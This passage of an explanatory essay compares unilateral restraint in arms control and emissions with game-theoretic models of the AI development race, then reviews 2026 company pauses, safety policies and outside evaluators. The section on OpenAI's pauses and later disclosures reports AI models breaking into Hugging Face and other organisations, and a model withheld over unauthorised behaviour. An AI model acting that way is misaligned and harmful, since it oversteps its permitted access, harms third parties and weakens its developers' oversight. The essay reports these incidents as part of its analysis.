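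The treaty might have come about without Kennedy's announcement. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and the public was worried about fallout. Both countries had finished large series of atmospheric tests by the end of 1962 and had carried out none since, so the United States gave up little in the short term by halting them. Kennedy announced in the same speech that the three governments had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow, so the speech didn't start those talks, though it may have improved them.

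The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took a bolder step with less success. In July 1985 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year, and continue the halt if the United States joined it. The United States refused. Gorbachev extended the halt several times anyway, while the Americans carried out more than twenty tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

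The Reagan administration argued that the United States needed tests to maintain and develop its weapons, that it couldn't be sure of detecting Soviet violations, and that the Soviet Union had just finished an intensive series of its own. If the administration believed that testing was necessary, testing was its best choice whatever the Soviet Union did. It may also have refused to stop more out of distrust than a fixed desire to test. A useful side effect of the Soviet halt was that in 1986 the Soviet authorities let American scientists set up seismometers near their main test site, which gave both sides practical experience of monitoring each other.

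In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another halt to nuclear testing, this time for a year. The United States carried out its last test in September 1992, after Congress voted for a moratorium. The Soviet step was much the same as in 1985, but the Cold War had ended, so many American politicians saw less need for new weapons. The changed situation explains the different American response better than any change in what Gorbachev did.

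### Two renunciations of weapons

President Richard Nixon went further than Kennedy by making his restraint unconditional. In November 1969 he announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. In 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that any treaty cover chemical and biological weapons together. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and both countries joined it.

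The Soviet government then secretly expanded its biological weapons work, much of it under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The convention had no system of inspections, so the Soviet Union could sign it, gain the diplomatic credit and continue to defect.

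It is also unclear how much the American decision contributed to the treaty. Britain had presented a draft of a separate biological convention before Nixon's announcement. His advisers considered biological weapons unpredictable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, and they worried that an American programme would encourage poorer countries to copy it. Giving up the weapons may therefore have been the best choice for the United States even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

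President George H. W. Bush's 1991 initiative received a much better response. On 27 September he announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Gorbachev announced comparable withdrawals eight days later, and Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. Both sides took thousands of weapons out of service without negotiating a treaty.

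Bush acted unilaterally partly because a treaty might have taken years and the Soviet Union was falling apart. Hardliners had attempted a coup in Moscow that August, and both governments wanted scattered weapons in secure storage. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July, so many short-range weapons in Europe no longer had a clear military purpose. Both sides therefore had strong reasons of their own to withdraw them. Bush's announcement probably made it easier for Gorbachev to act quickly, but Gorbachev was not giving up weapons his country still badly wanted. Without inspections, outsiders also could not confirm how fully Russia kept its promises.

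### When one country cuts its emissions

A unilateral step can also weaken a country's position in later negotiations. The economist Michael Hoel (1991) studied this in *Global Environmental Problems: The Effects of Unilateral Actions Taken by One Country*, using a model in which two countries are both harmed by their combined emissions. He considered what happens when one country cuts its emissions by more than its own interests require, both when the two never reach an agreement and when they negotiate one afterwards.

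When one country cuts its emissions without an agreement, the other may respond by emitting more, because each further unit of pollution does less damage when the total is lower. Suppose each country gains 12*e* − *e*²/2 from emitting *e* and suffers damage of *E*²/2 from total emissions *E*. Its best reply is to subtract the other country's emissions from 12 and emit half the result. In equilibrium each emits 4, for a total of 8. If Country A cuts its emissions to 2, Country B raises its own to 5, which cancels half the cut, so the total still falls, but only to 7.

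If countries are going to negotiate a treaty, early cuts by one of them can leave total emissions higher than if it had waited, depending on the countries' costs. When country A makes some of its cuts before the talks, it has less to offer in exchange for cuts by country B, and B has less to lose if the talks fail. B can then hold out for terms that require less of it.

In a simplified example of this bargaining effect, two countries can each cut up to 10 units. Each unit costs the country that cuts it 3 and benefits each country by 2, so neither will cut anything without a treaty. Suppose they trade cuts one for one in negotiations.

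| | A's total cut | B's total cut | Combined cut | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No treaty, A waits** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **No treaty, A cuts 4 alone** | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 8 |
| **Treaty, A waits** | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| **Treaty, A cuts 4 first** | 10 | 6 | 16 | 2 | 14 |

A's early cut lowers emissions by 4 if there is never a treaty, but raises them by 4 if there is one, because A then has only 6 units left to trade. A could ask B to match the first 4 as well, but B has less reason to agree because it already benefits from them. So whether A should go first depends on how likely it thinks a treaty is, and on whether its early cuts make one more likely.

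A country can partly avoid this problem by making some of its offer conditional. In 2007 the European Union's leaders committed to cutting emissions by 20 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020, and offered to cut them by 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable commitments. This left the EU with something to bargain with, although it did not adopt the higher target for 2020.

Hoel's result also depends on A's early action leaving B's costs and options unchanged. If A instead spends its money on developing cheaper solar panels, B's cost of cutting emissions may fall from 3 to below 2, in which case B will cut them for its own benefit.

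### What the successful steps had in common

The nuclear cases differ in several ways that might explain the responses.

| | Condition attached | Could the other side check? | Did the other side have its own reasons to reciprocate? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kennedy, 1963** | Others must also refrain | Yes, atmospheric tests are hard to hide | Yes | Treaty within two months |
| **Nixon, 1969** | None | Hardly at all | Apparently not | Treaty that the Soviet Union secretly broke |
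| **Gorbachev, 1985** | Renewal at first depended on the other side | Mostly, but the two sides disputed how well | Not in the Reagan administration's view | More American tests |
| **Bush, 1991** | None for most of the withdrawals | Only partly | Yes | Similar withdrawals announced within eight days |

Kennedy and Bush both got the response they hoped for. In each case, the other side already had reasons to cooperate, and the first step made it easier to do so soon. Each president also kept enough protection to survive a poor response. Kennedy could continue testing underground, and Bush kept the long-range missiles that deterred an attack. Both asked for a specific response that the other government could give quickly. Bush's withdrawals were mostly unconditional, so attaching a condition was not essential. Verification seems to have mattered most where the other side was still tempted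 to cheat, as with biological weapons.

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these features, and people tend to remember the initiatives that worked. Suppose governments had taken fifty unilateral steps, each with a public announcement, and only five had brought a response. Someone who studied only those five might credit the announcements, without seeing that the other forty-five steps were announced too. Leaders also choose when to act. If Kennedy and Bush went first because they expected a good response, their success is weak evidence of what would happen to someone who went first without that expectation.

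Whether a first step seems to have worked can depend on when it is judged. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing. The United States and Britain went ahead with their planned tests, and the Soviet Union resumed its own that autumn. In November all three stopped, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union began testing again in September 1961. The Soviet step looks like a failure in the summer of 1958, a success in 1959 and a failure again in 1961. A fair assessment of such cases would set the dates for judging each one in advance, include first steps that nobody answered, and compare all the first steps with periods when neither side went first.

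## Which game are AI developers playing?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. In 2023 the heads of three leading frontier developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies have kept competing to build more capable systems. For frontier developers, cooperating means slowing down enough to make their systems safe, and defecting means racing ahead.

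The competition between AI developers is a prisoner's dilemma only if a developer would prefer to race even when it was sure that nobody else would. That depends on how dangerous the developer thinks the race is to itself. People often call the competition a prisoner's dilemma because they expect that if one firm slows down, a rival will just press ahead. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen among those who have made versions of this argument. But the argument also fits a stag hunt, in which a firm would race if it expected its rival to.

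### When racing alone pays

Suppose two developers each decide whether to race to build a system far more capable than today's. The first to succeed gains 10 and the other loses 10, unless the system causes a disaster, which costs each of them 90. If neither races, both get 0. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. When the chance of disaster is *d*, a developer that races alone expects

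10(1 − *d*) − 90*d*,

which is positive only if *d* is below 10 per cent. The table shows one developer's expected payoffs under three beliefs about the risk.

| Chance of disaster | Racing alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holding back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5% whoever races** | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **20% whoever races** | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |
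| **5% if one races, 20% if both do** | 5 | 0 | −18 | −14 | Chicken |

In the first two rows, a developer's best reply to a rival that races is to race too. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 5 at 5 per cent, so the developer still races. At 20 per cent it is worth −10, so the developer would rather nobody built the system. The researcher Katja Grace made a similar point in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, where she contrasted an arms race with a "suicide race".

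The crossover depends on how large the loss from a disaster would be. If the loss were 990 instead of 90, racing alone would stop being worthwhile at a 1 per cent risk. If it were only 10, racing alone would stop being worthwhile at 50 per cent. A developer that counts only its own lost profits will therefore put the crossover much higher than one that also counts everyone else's losses.

The third row covers the case where competition itself makes disaster more likely, because two hurried developers take less care than one that isn't rushed. Joining the race is then worse for a developer than losing it, so each wants to race only if the other doesn't. This case, a game of chicken, gets less attention than the other two, but it matters for anyone thinking of holding back first, because a developer known to be holding back gives its rival a reason to race.

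Even if the situation is a stag hunt, it isn't easy to solve. At a 20 per cent risk, a developer should hold back if it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will. At 11 per cent, just past the crossover, it has to be 90 per cent sure, because racing alone is then only slightly worse than holding back together, while being left behind is still a large loss. As in the weakest-link game, more players make this harder. At the 44 per cent threshold, a developer with four independent rivals has to be about 82 per cent sure of each.

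### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play competing technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff, earning 2.4 against Safe and 2 against Unsafe, while Safe earned 1 against Safe and 0.6 against Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

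The player who had gone further won a prize of 100, or each player won 50 if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the experimenters set. A player who always chose Unsafe against someone who always chose Safe would earn 2.4 in each of nine rounds plus the prize of 100, for a total of 121.6. The expected payoff is that total multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. The same calculation gives the rest of the table, which covers players who make the same choice in every round.

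| Maximum risk | Unsafe alone | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| **30%** | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **60%** | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| **90%** | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| **95%** | 6.1 | 59 | 3.4 | 5.4 | Safe is dominant |

*Deadlock* is a game in which racing is dominant and both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so there is no dilemma to solve. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma at a maximum risk of about 13 per cent. Mutual racing remains the only equilibrium up to about 51.5 per cent. At that point, 121.6 times the chance of avoiding a setback falls to 59, so this boundary again marks where racing alone stops being advantageous. Between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, mutual racing and mutual safety are both equilibria, and above 92.1 per cent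 only mutual safety is. The rules of the race are the same in every row, and changing the maximum risk alone moves the players through four different games.

A player who always chooses Safe does badly once others can respond to earlier moves. Suppose the rival chooses Unsafe in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Against a player who always chooses Safe, the rival plays Safe from then on and finishes half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, it wins the prize of 100 with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han found that, with conditional strategies in the model, always playing Safe was not an equilibrium at any of the three risks they tested (10, 60 and 90 per cent). At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium was for both players to play tit for tat. A developer that slows down alone in this race needs to be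 ready to speed up again. However, this result depends on the winner taking the whole prize, and few real markets give everything to a firm that is half a step ahead.

### What the participants did

The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their willingness to take gambles would predict how they played. The results supported neither prediction. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, Unsafe was the more common choice even though two players who always chose it would expect 6.8 each, compared with 59 each for two who always chose Safe.

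The rise to 64 per cent at the lowest risk is hard to interpret, because the researchers added that condition later and used different participants. South Africans made up about 69 per cent of the later group, compared with 23 per cent of the group at 60 per cent.

The clearest pattern was that people copied their opponents. In one of the simpler statistical models, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. That effect was only narrowly statistically significant, in a model that also included each player's first choice, and it applied when both players had just played Safe. Both findings came from analyses the researchers chose after seeing the data. Still, the copying fits what people do in public-goods games, and it means that one player's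 restraint had some chance of being copied.

The experiment leaves out the possibility that worries people most about AI, a disaster that harms everyone. A setback hurt only the player who had won by taking risks, and the loser kept whatever it had earned. Playing safe therefore protected a player from a reckless rival, which is why Safe becomes dominant at very high risks. A company that holds back has no such protection if its rival's system causes a disaster.

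### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race game, each against a copy of itself, at the same three levels of risk.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **Humans** | 56% |
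| **Gemini-3-Flash** | 73% |
| **Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite** | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two from Google. Models with similar averages can play very differently. Claude Opus 5 averaged 33 per cent by choosing Unsafe nearly every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, while GPT-5-nano hardly reacted to the risk. When the researchers sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns, human players used all eleven, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

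The models were also easy to steer. Changing a sentence in the instructions to describe the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. Human players' measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of one further model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. The larger models may do better than this small one, but the study's results are poor evidence of how an AI system would advise a real company. They show only that two AI advisers given identical rules can recommend opposite policies.

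### Skimping on safety to finish first

In the best-known early model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each team has a fixed capability and can choose any safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system is safe. If the system is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If the system is unsafe, it causes a disaster and everyone gets 0.

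Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing just under *s* − 0.2. That is worthwhile only if

*s* − 0.2 > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* > 0.2/*e*.

The leader therefore can't set its safety level above 0.2/*e* without risking defeat. If losing is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), the maximum is 0.2, and the race ends in disaster four times out of five. If *e* is 0.5, the maximum is 0.4. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe, because the other team would rather lose to a careful winner than take the risks needed to win. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more enmity and more teams tend to make disaster more likely.

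In this model, the effect of one team's extra caution depends on whether the other team finds out in time. When *e* is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the other team chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader switches to complete safety without the other team noticing, the other team wins with its safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If the leader publicly commits to complete safety first, the other team can win with a safety level just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster falls to about 20 per cent. The leader loses the race, but its expected payoff is nearly 0.4, about the same as before. With *e* at 1, it would get nothing, so a leader that hates losing that much would never do this.

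Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the winner's safety level is one half if nobody knows who is ahead. If everybody knows, the safety level equals the leader's lead in capability, which averages one third. A team that doesn't know who is ahead keeps some caution because it may be well ahead, while teams that know they are close cut their caution to almost nothing.

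The weakest assumption is that each team chooses only once and some team always finishes. Under this assumption, a team cannot respond to a rival slowing down by doing the same, and the teams cannot agree to stop.

### Waiting for safety to catch up

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment and see each other do so. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people currently know how to handle, rises at a steady rate *g*. A firm at full speed advances at a rate of 1, which is faster than *g*. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow as that firm gets further above it.

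A firm's profits rise with its own capability, at a rate α, and fall with its rival's capability, at a smaller rate β. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant λ above the threshold. *Pacing* means advancing at the same rate as safety. Two firms that pace together give up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β) compared with racing together, but avoid the risk λ. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because the rival keeps growing anyway. These two quantities, which are 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, divide the possible values of λ into three ranges.

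| Risk of disaster above the threshold | Is racing by both an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.5** | Yes | No |
| **0.5 to 1** | Yes | Yes |
| **Above 1** | No | Yes |

The middle range resembles a stag hunt. Both firms earn more when both pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down if the other is set on racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows to the pace of safety until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, the danger is over for good. If the rival always races, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start.

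In the pacing equilibrium, any pause starts with the leader. A firm that is behind races to catch up, which adds no danger because the danger depends only on the most capable system. The leader may pause immediately or first race to a chosen distance above the threshold. Either way, it then waits until its rival or safety catches up. If safety is too far behind, the leader never stops, because the lost growth and the danger from existing systems during the wait would be too great. A developer may therefore have a good reason to pause early in a race but not later.

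When the risk is above 1, a leader gains from a brief slowdown even if its rival never slows. Cooperating is then the leader's best response, as it was for the largest member of one of Olson's privileged groups.

A developer might also move the boundaries. If the risk is constant, both boundaries are proportional to 1 − *g*. If the risk is 0.9 and safety research speeds up enough to raise *g* from 0.5 to 0.6, the upper boundary falls from 1 to 0.8, and it is no longer an equilibrium for both developers to race. Fudenberg and Koh treat *g* as fixed. But if one firm can raise *g* by publishing safety research that its rival can use, that firm changes the game for both.

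Secrecy makes joint pacing harder to sustain here. If a firm can develop a system internally before its rival sees it, the firm can build a lead before the rival responds, as Firm B could when it overfished for two seasons undetected. With a constant risk of 0.9, a discount rate of 3 and the other numbers as before, joint pacing survives only if this delay is at most about 0.6 of a unit of time. Armstrong and colleagues' result about information is the opposite because their teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close makes a team reckless. The same knowledge protects cooperation when a team can respond to a rival's speed by changing its own.

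The model's weakest assumption is that both firms always know and agree on the exact capability threshold at which a system becomes dangerous. Real developers disagree about how much safety research is enough, and a firm that wants to race can claim that the threshold is higher than its rival thinks.

### When the rival is already racing

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can perform all human cognitive tasks. Two players can deploy such a system, and whoever does so first takes nearly all the benefit. If the system doesn't share its developer's aims, it ruins both of them equally. Let *V* be the value of a safe system, π the probability that it is safe, *D* the cost of ruin to each player and *I* the cost of deploying. If the second player gets nothing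 from a safe system, the payoffs are

- for the first to deploy, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the other player, −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from ruin is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. Suppose *V* is 10, π is 0.8, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. The first player expects −13 and the other −20, so each wants to be first, although both would prefer that nobody deployed. Tan uses "suicide region" for the cases where players deploy at an expected loss. A larger *D* expands this region because it increases the loss without weakening the motive to go first.

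The same cancellation occurs in the first table of this section. If its rival races, a developer gains 9.5 by racing instead of holding back at a 5 per cent risk, and 8 at a 20 per cent risk. The loss of 90 from a disaster doesn't affect either figure, but it counts in full if the rival holds back. This explains most of the disagreement with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from an unsafe system exceeds the advantage of being first. As Tan points out, they study players who have not yet started racing, while his players assume the other is accelerating. They therefore calculate the best reply to restraint, while he calculates the best reply to racing, which is different in a stag hunt.

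Tan's model implies that a developer that slows down alone gives up the prize and is no safer, but this assumes that its rival would still deploy straight away, with the same chance of ruin, after its only competitor had gone. Under Tan's payoffs, a rival with no competitor would not deploy at an expected loss of 13 when it could wait and get 0. If safety improves with time, as Tan assumes, and *V* stays at 10, the rival would wait until π reached about 92 per cent. The developer that withdrew would then expect to lose about 8, compared with 13 if it had deployed first. Withdrawal helps only if it is permanent, the rival believes that it is, and no third developer is close behind. The last condition is the hardest to meet because there are several frontier developers.

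Developers may also disagree about whose system would be safer. If a player believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, it gains an extra 100 × 0.1 = 10 from going first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This premium grows with *D*, so the player that fears disaster most has the strongest reason to race. Two players can each believe that their own system would be safer, but at least one of them must be wrong.

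Tan's proposed remedies change the payoffs. If the winner had to give the other player half of the benefit, neither would have a motive to go first, because both would gain equally from a safe system and only the first would pay to deploy it. One developer could offer this share without waiting for a law, but its rival would have to trust it to keep that promise once it had become far more powerful.

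### Five factors that favour cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield list five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. The first is about beliefs, and the other four correspond to the four payoffs in a two-player table.

| Factor | What it means for a developer |
|---|---|
| **High trust** | It is confident that others will cooperate |
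| **Shared upside** | It expects more from mutual cooperation |
| **Low exposure** | It loses less if it cooperates and others don't |
| **Low advantage** | It gains less by defecting while others cooperate |
| **Shared downside** | It expects less from mutual defection |

The list suggests separate things to work on, but they are not interchangeable. In the 5 per cent row of the first table, where racing alone is worth 5, no amount of trust helps. Reducing the advantage of racing alone by more than 5 turns the game into a stag hunt, and trust then matters a great deal. A large enough shared downside turns it into chicken, as in the third row, where a developer that trusts its rival to hold back has a reason to race.

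A developer acting alone has more influence over some of these factors than others. It can reduce its rival's exposure by promising to share its profits if it wins, or reduce its rival's advantage by helping customers prefer careful suppliers. It can earn trust by letting outsiders inspect its work. It has less influence over the shared downside, which depends mostly on how dangerous the technology is.

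### Rivals who disagree about the danger

In all the tables so far, both players have the same beliefs. Suppose instead that Developer A puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent and Developer B puts it at 20 per cent. A then has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and B has those of a stag hunt. A races whatever B does, and B races too because it expects A to race. A expects a payoff of −4.5, and B expects −18.

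If B, the more worried of the two, holds back alone, A's best reply is still to race, and B expects a payoff of −26. As in Schelling's example, if A promised unconditionally to hold back, B would too, and both would get 0. But a developer that sees little danger is unlikely to think of making such a promise. Promising would raise A's payoff from −4.5 to 0, but A would know this only if it knew how worried B was. If A thought B was as relaxed as itself, it would expect to get −14 by promising.

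B might do better to persuade A that the risk is higher. If A came to believe that the chance of disaster was above 10 per cent, it would no longer expect to gain by racing alone, and the two would be in the same stag hunt. A would have reason to doubt B's warning, because B gains if A slows down, whether or not the warning is true. Evidence that A can check for itself, such as a test it can repeat on its own systems, avoids this problem. But if the evidence raised A's estimate only from 5 to 11 per cent, A would need to be 90 per cent sure that B would hold back before doing so itself, so B would also have to show that it was holding back.

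## What happened when AI companies held back first

Since 2023, AI companies have tried to show restraint by publishing policies on when they would stop. In 2026, some also delayed training, withheld a model or let outsiders inspect their work. The companies gave up little by publishing the policies, because most of the restrictions applied to systems that nobody had built yet.

### Promises on paper

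In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the last. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts that Anthropic also promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would know the next level's requirements before reaching it. Except in extreme emergencies, these commitments did not depend on what rivals did.

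OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Anthropic's example may have encouraged them, but governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain had asked the leading companies to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised to do so at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024.

Anthropic weakened its promise as its models approached the levels the promise covered. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because tests suggested the model might help novices make biological weapons. By then its policy contained general thresholds for ASL-4, but not the detailed warning-sign tests the company had promised in 2023. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. In Schelling's terms, this was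 a weak commitment because Anthropic could rewrite it alone and faced no penalty for doing so.

The companies had also begun to make their promises depend on what their rivals did. In the October 2024 revision, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because it would then add little to the risk. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It added that it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly.

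In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Under its new policy, it would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

With these changes, the companies moved from nearly unilateral cooperation to a fragile kind of conditional cooperation. It is fragile because one careless company can release another from its safeguards even if everyone else keeps theirs. If OpenAI loosened its requirements in response to a reckless release, it could give the next company grounds to do the same, much as one person breaking a window led the rest of Granovetter's crowd to join in.

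### Refusing a government customer

Anthropic's most expensive refusal was over how customers may use a model, not the speed of development. In July 2025, the company won a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. The department later demanded the freedom to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, led by co-founder Dario Amodei, refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

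On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued in March, and its executives told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, though the lawsuit gave them a reason to estimate high. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

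OpenAI gained most directly. It announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban and said the agreement contained similar limits. If those limits are as strong as Anthropic's, Anthropic lost a customer but helped establish a restriction that its rival also accepted. If they are weaker, the department replaced Anthropic with a less strict supplier.

Anthropic gained something too, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's US download chart that weekend. By September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described the company as winning the AI race, with two consecutive profitable quarters and a stock-market listing on the way. The dispute did not ruin Anthropic, though the company may have earned less than it would have without the ban.

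### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused work several times in 2026, each time after its systems misbehaved. On 21 July it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement-learning training, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

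In September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over unauthorised behaviour that worried the company's researchers, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. OpenAI later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

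These pauses did not depend on what rivals did, but they are poor tests of unilateral cooperation. A fishing firm that calls in its boats because the hulls leak is not sacrificing anything for the other firm. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, since a model that attacks strangers' computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and drives away customers.

It is also hard to tell what rivals gained. On 17 September, Karpf described Anthropic as ahead. That was before OpenAI's late-September pause and the shelved release, so neither can explain the lead. The August pause came earlier, but it lasted only two weeks, and Anthropic's position reflected years of work.

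The companies' disclosures spread more visibly than their pauses did. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into three organisations, which it had discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. KTVU dates a similar case at Meta to 5 August. On 18 September, Google disclosed, only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. OpenAI's admission may have made the others' easier, but it wasn't entirely voluntary either, because Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion.

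### Letting evaluators in

On 12 September one company followed another within a day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting "embedded evaluators", outsiders with continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei called on governments to require the same of rivals, but did not make Anthropic's promise depend on it.

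OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would do so too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. OpenAI might therefore have taken a similar step anyway. But incidents and internal discussion don't explain why, within hours, it adopted the specific measure Anthropic had just announced.

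Like a fishing firm that publishes its catch, a company that gives evaluators such access can make its claim of restraint believable. The value of the access depends on what the evaluators can see and publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that Anthropic and OpenAI had each sought significant control over publication because they were concerned about trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible, and on 15 October it announced an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

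OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell well short of Altman's promise. The table compares the two companies' arrangements.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators** | Six METR staff, with others at an earlier stage | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
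| **Access** | About the same as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, records and staff, agreed for each project |
| **Known limits** | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Short pilots, with no access to the company's internal chat |
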